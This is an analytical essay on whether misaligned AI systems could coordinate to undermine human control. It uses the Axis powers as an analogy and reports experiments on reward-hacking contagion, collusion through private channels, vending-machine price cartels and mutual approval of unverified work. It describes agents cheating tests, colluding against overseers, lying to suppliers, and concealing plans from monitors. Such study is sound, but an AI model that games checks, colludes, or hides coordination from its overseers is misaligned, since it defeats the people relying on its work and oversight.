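Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even extremely intelligent systems may fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to a fight. In one example, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both would rather attend either concert together than go alone, but if they must choose separately, they have no reliable way to pick the same one.

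The stakes are higher when two systems are dividing territory or resources. One system might commit to rejecting any offer it considers unfair, so that nobody can exploit it. If the other then makes a final offer based on a different idea of fairness, the result may be war. The systems may also start from different beliefs, so that one mistakes the other's serious threat for a bluff. Greater intelligence may not help, because there can be several reasonable rules for dividing the gains, each favouring a different side, and the systems would have to bargain again to choose one.

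Torges thinks that such failures are much more likely between systems that developers have built independently. A system learns to deal with the partners it meets in training, and a system built elsewhere may have learned different habits. Torges compares this to human experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or reject the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually ranged from 42 to 48 per cent of the sum, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

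Two advanced systems might still reason their way to a rule that both find tolerable. Torges accepts this possibility but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems. If they failed to agree, that might not help us, because a war between AIs could kill people. Even systems that do what their developers want could end up at war, as the American and Soviet governments nearly did over Cuba in 1962.

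### The Axis obstacles applied to AI systems

The Axis seldom comes up in this debate. In one online exchange, a participant cited it as a coalition of necessity between powers with conflicting aims, and said they would almost certainly have turned on one another after winning. This is an example of misaligned powers joining forces, but the participant did not discuss how little they planned together. The comparison below is therefore an inference from a single historical case involving governments.

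Copies of one model share their training and usually their owner, and may run in the same data centres, whereas systems built by rival developers may share none of these. Deep-1 in the scenario falls between the two cases. It is a retrained version of an earlier American model that Chinese hackers had stolen, so it is related to Agent-4, the system it merges with.

The Axis powers withheld plans from one another partly because they feared leaks, and the Americans were reading the Japanese ambassador's telegrams from Berlin. Rival AI systems would have a similar problem, because a message clear enough for an unfamiliar system might also be clear to an overseer. An overseer could also pose as another AI and ask about the plan. On the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, a reader objected that the conspirators would have to prove their strength to Elara while hiding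 the weapons that gave them that strength. The need for secrecy is much less of an obstacle for copies of the same system, which might all arrive at the same plan without sending any messages.

Rival systems would have good reason to mistrust each other, since each would know that the other was willing to deceive its own developer. They might overcome this by inspecting each other's weights, but only if they could access and understand them. Copies of the same model can predict one another better, but they can also predict betrayal if the model would betray its partner.

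**Conflicting aims.** Germany and Japan never agreed on which enemy to beat first. Misaligned AI systems might also disagree about whom to oppose. Although human control stands in the way of all of them, a system built by one company might gain most from the ruin of a competitor, and might help its own developer bring this about. Even copies with identical training may have conflicting goals. For example, each may want a high reward for itself, just as two applicants for the same job each want it for themselves.

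**Distance** hardly matters to machines that can send a message around the world in a fraction of a second. It also explains little of the Axis's lack of joint strategy, since Germany and Italy were neighbours and Mussolini still surprised Hitler. Developers can recreate some of the effect of distance by keeping systems on separate networks, though this is harder across several companies than within one.

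The Axis had no body that could settle disputes or hold its members to a plan. Two rival AI systems would lack one too, unless they could build a joint successor that both trusted. That would be a better solution than any human alliance has had, since even the British and American members of the Combined Chiefs of Staff still answered to separate governments. Copies of the same AI system could coordinate through a much simpler arrangement, such as a rule that the oldest instance decides.

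**Confidence in winning alone** was the best single explanation for the Axis powers' lack of a joint strategy, but it is the least reassuring one when applied to AI systems. A system far ahead of its rivals might see no need for partners and could be dangerous without them. Systems too weak to defeat people alone would have the strongest reason to combine. In the scenario, Agent-4 looks for an ally when it expects its developer to act against it, much as Italy asked for German tanks after its defeat in Egypt. Several systems of similar strength could therefore be more inclined to cooperate than Germany was in 1941, especially if people were close to catching them.

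Independently built rival AI systems would probably face most of these obstacles, at least until they could verify each other's intentions. Copies of the same model would face few of them, so the Axis powers' failure to coordinate should not much reassure a company that uses one copy to check another.

### Threats that add up

Misaligned systems might not need to coordinate. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, one participant points to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru, who fought each other during the conquests. In 1520 Hernán Cortés had to leave the Aztec capital to fight a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, but he still took the city the following year. He also had tens of thousands of local allies, so divisions among the people under attack mattered at least as much as unity among the attackers.

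Germany, Italy and Japan forced their enemies to divide their forces without agreeing on a plan. Several AI systems could have the same effect on the people who respond to AI incidents. If one sabotaged a power grid while another stole money to buy computing power, each would make the other harder to investigate. A system that noticed responders were busy with another could choose that moment to act, much as Mussolini entered the war when Germany had nearly beaten France.

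Separate attempts can also hinder each other. Germany gave all its enemies a powerful new ally by invading the Soviet Union. An AI system that tried to seize control too early might likewise lead governments to shut down others that had escaped suspicion. This would happen only if people noticed the failed attempt, understood it and were willing to switch off systems they had come to rely on.

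## What experiments show about coordination among AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments on how AI agents treat one another. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, for example by writing code or sending email. Most of the experiments used ordinary commercial models in simulated tasks with nothing to take over, so they test the arguments about misaligned systems only indirectly. But they show how readily current agents make joint plans and whether they keep to them.

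Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which a group of AI agents can go wrong:

- Miscoordination: the agents want the same thing but fail to act together. Two of them may do the same job while another job goes undone.
- Conflict: the agents want different things and cannot reach or keep an agreement that would suit them all better than fighting.
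- Collusion: the agents do cooperate, but at the expense of people who wanted them to compete or to check one another.

Misaligned systems would have to avoid the first two failures to achieve the third.

### Cheating by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, writing down the design and predictions before running them. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could therefore only fail the test or report it, so an agent that made its code pass was cheating. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

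Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents, whose members could see what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In the first round, when there were no earlier submissions to see, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who later saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

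Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

These agents were imitating one another and had no common plan. A cheating agent passed the test whatever the others did, so it had no need of partners and nothing to settle with them. Several of Vaid's comparisons support this:

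- When the cheater recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated. Without the recommendation, 54 of 84 did.
- When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still copied it. All 84 copied it when it came from a teammate.
- On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, which would be odd for a group that had agreed to cheat.

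Vaid thinks the agents mainly treated an accepted cheat as permission. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, which is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Much of the copying that permission doesn't explain probably happened because the record also showed agents a method that worked on a test they could not pass honestly.

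The agents all had the same task, and in most of the experiments they saw one another's code but didn't exchange messages. They broke an explicit rule, so they were acting against people's wishes. This is closest to Christiano's scenario in which misbehaviour spreads without a deal, except that Vaid's agents risked very little by misbehaving first.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up in time. After one warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one already recorded as accepted. Vaid cites a similar case from Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which agents reported a cheat to the group but could not stop it.

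Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results varied widely among other models. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

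### Private channels in cooperative teams

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested something more like a conspiracy. They gave teams of agents a shared task, such as scheduling meetings, dividing up software jobs or transferring hospital patients. The agents talked for several rounds, and then each chose its own actions. The tasks have a known scoring rule *F*, so the researchers could define collusion by its cost to the team. A coalition of two or more agents is collusive if

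*F*(reference result) − *F*(result with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is a chosen threshold and the reference is what the team achieves without collusion.

They also measured whether the coalition did better than its teammates. For each agent, they calculated how much more credit it could have earned by changing only its own action, then compared the average shortfall inside and outside the coalition. A larger shortfall among the outsiders meant that the coalition had an advantage. Separately, another AI model read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

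In their main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel in addition to the public one, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with those of teams that had only the public channel. They then repeated the test with instructions to maximise the pair's own reward. The table shows how many of 19 models changed.

| Change compared with public channel only | Private channel | Private channel and instructions |
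|---|---|---|
| Coalition's advantage increased | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude even without instructions. The first column is weak evidence for this. If the private channel made no difference and each model's result was equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would still go up about a third of the time. One of the private messages they print as an example also seems quite innocent, since the agent names the job it is taking and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. The second column is much stronger evidence, but it shows that models can collude when told to, which is less surprising.

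Agents often planned in their messages to collude but then chose actions that did not carry out the plan, a pattern the study calls "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, the ratings of the messages were almost unrelated to the advantage that the coalitions gained. Somebody who read only the messages would therefore have misjudged many of the models, some as more collusive than they were and others as less.

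Some coalitions also failed because their members coordinated badly. In the software task, colluding agents tried to persuade their teammates, for example by claiming authority or offering to trade favours. In the worst cases, these tactics increased the coalition's own shortfall to more than two and a half times its level without persuasion, because the colluders all went for the same attractive job. In the hospital task, coalitions reliably achieved their aims when one member controlled the shared supplies, but coalitions made up only of hospital departments often had too few options to do much.

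The researchers designed these teams to share a goal and talk freely. Pairs told to favour themselves or sabotage the task were following the researchers' instructions when they worked against the people who had set it. The private channel also gave each pair more room to talk, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

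### Price agreements between rival models

Most teams in *COLOSSEUM* consisted of copies of one model, but Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulation in which models from different developers compete. According to its *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately and told it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance.

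The agents therefore had opposed goals and could communicate, as rival AI systems probably would. Four sets of games in 2026 went as follows.

| Games | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
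| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

In the first games, Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors to coordinate prices, according to the website Claude World. Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model praised its own "pricing coordination". But it also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar plan by Fable 5 to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

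An earlier experiment with models from 2025 produced price-fixing that the instructions had not suggested. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, agents trading in a simulated auction could chat, and many agreed on minimum prices and took turns at the profitable trades. With Grok 4, 75 per cent of games scored at least 7 for illegality, compared with 51 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

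So models from rival developers can agree on a joint policy quickly, in plain English, without reading each other's code. It is less clear whether they were acting against people's interests. A cartel overcharges customers and is usually illegal, and Hammond and colleagues would count it as collusion. But the agents' owner had asked only for profit. Some commentators think it is fine for a model to play a business game ruthlessly if it can tell a game from reality, while others expect an honest model to refuse anyway. In either case, the agents were taking their instructions too far rather than joining forces against the people who gave them.

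### Broken agreements

Such agreements were fragile in the July games. The agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). The cut reduced its 65-cent margin by only one cent, and it could take the other agents' customers.

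Sizov (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним"* ("Claude Opus 5 became 'ruthless'"), reports that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but wrote that it would not report Sol to head office, because undercutting was competition, not fraud. It then matched Sol's price of $2.14. Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first. The management acknowledged every report but acted on none.

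Opus 5 was the victim only briefly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model broke truces, invented supplier bids and ignored refunds.

This is conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it. It supports the view that people could set rival systems against each other, since Sol informed on a partner without being offered a reward. But Sol's complaint was plainly self-serving, and a manager who believed it would have punished the wrong agent, or at least only one of the two at fault.

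The price war is limited evidence of how AI agents would act in a joint attempt to end human control. A price agreement is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but such an attempt might be more like a stag hunt, in which neither hunter gains by deserting the other. Agents that cheat on prices could still cooperate against humans. The stakes in the price war were also low, since an agent that broke a truce could expect to trade with the same rivals the next week.

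The behaviour also changed quickly from one model to the next. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels than with earlier models, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 revived them that summer. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, and that neither of its two rivals colluded. All three still lied to suppliers, so they had not become honest in general. The samples are small, with four games in September, and whether two rival models will collude seems to depend heavily on how their developers last trained them.

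### Same-model and mixed groups

The teams in *COLOSSEUM* had a shared objective and the vending-machine agents did not, so comparing them cannot show that copies of one model cooperate while different models cheat each other. A fair test would keep the task the same and change only the models.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closest to showing a joint strategy among AI agents. Cahyono ran GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on a task designed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents check each other's work under a rule they cannot satisfy, while the reward favours approval. Pairs of agents drifted into approving work that neither had verified, some of them after an explicit agreement. The agents had the same incentive, could communicate and clearly acted against the interests of the people relying on the checks. Cahyono saved each pair's history once collusion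 had formed, then resumed it with one thing changed.

One change replaced a member of the pair with a newcomer. If the reward for approval had stopped, the newcomer never approved unverified work, though the remaining colluder sometimes still did. If the reward was still in place, the two began colluding again, even when the newcomer was a different model. In this task, a common incentive was enough to make different models collude, without a common origin or a shared past.

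This weakens the case for preventing collusion simply by having another company's model do the checking. However, the task was easy to collude on. Each agent only had to approve what it was shown, the benefit was immediate, and there was nothing to divide afterwards. Rival systems planning something larger would face the problems of bargaining and trust that this task left out.

Cahyono also tried to end the collusion between established pairs. Telling the agents that the reward had stopped did not end it, and a penalty had no significant effect. Fully wiping the agents' memory ended it in every case, but a partial wipe often failed. Making the rule possible to follow also worked, and the same agents then rejected planted faulty work as reliably as agents that had never colluded.
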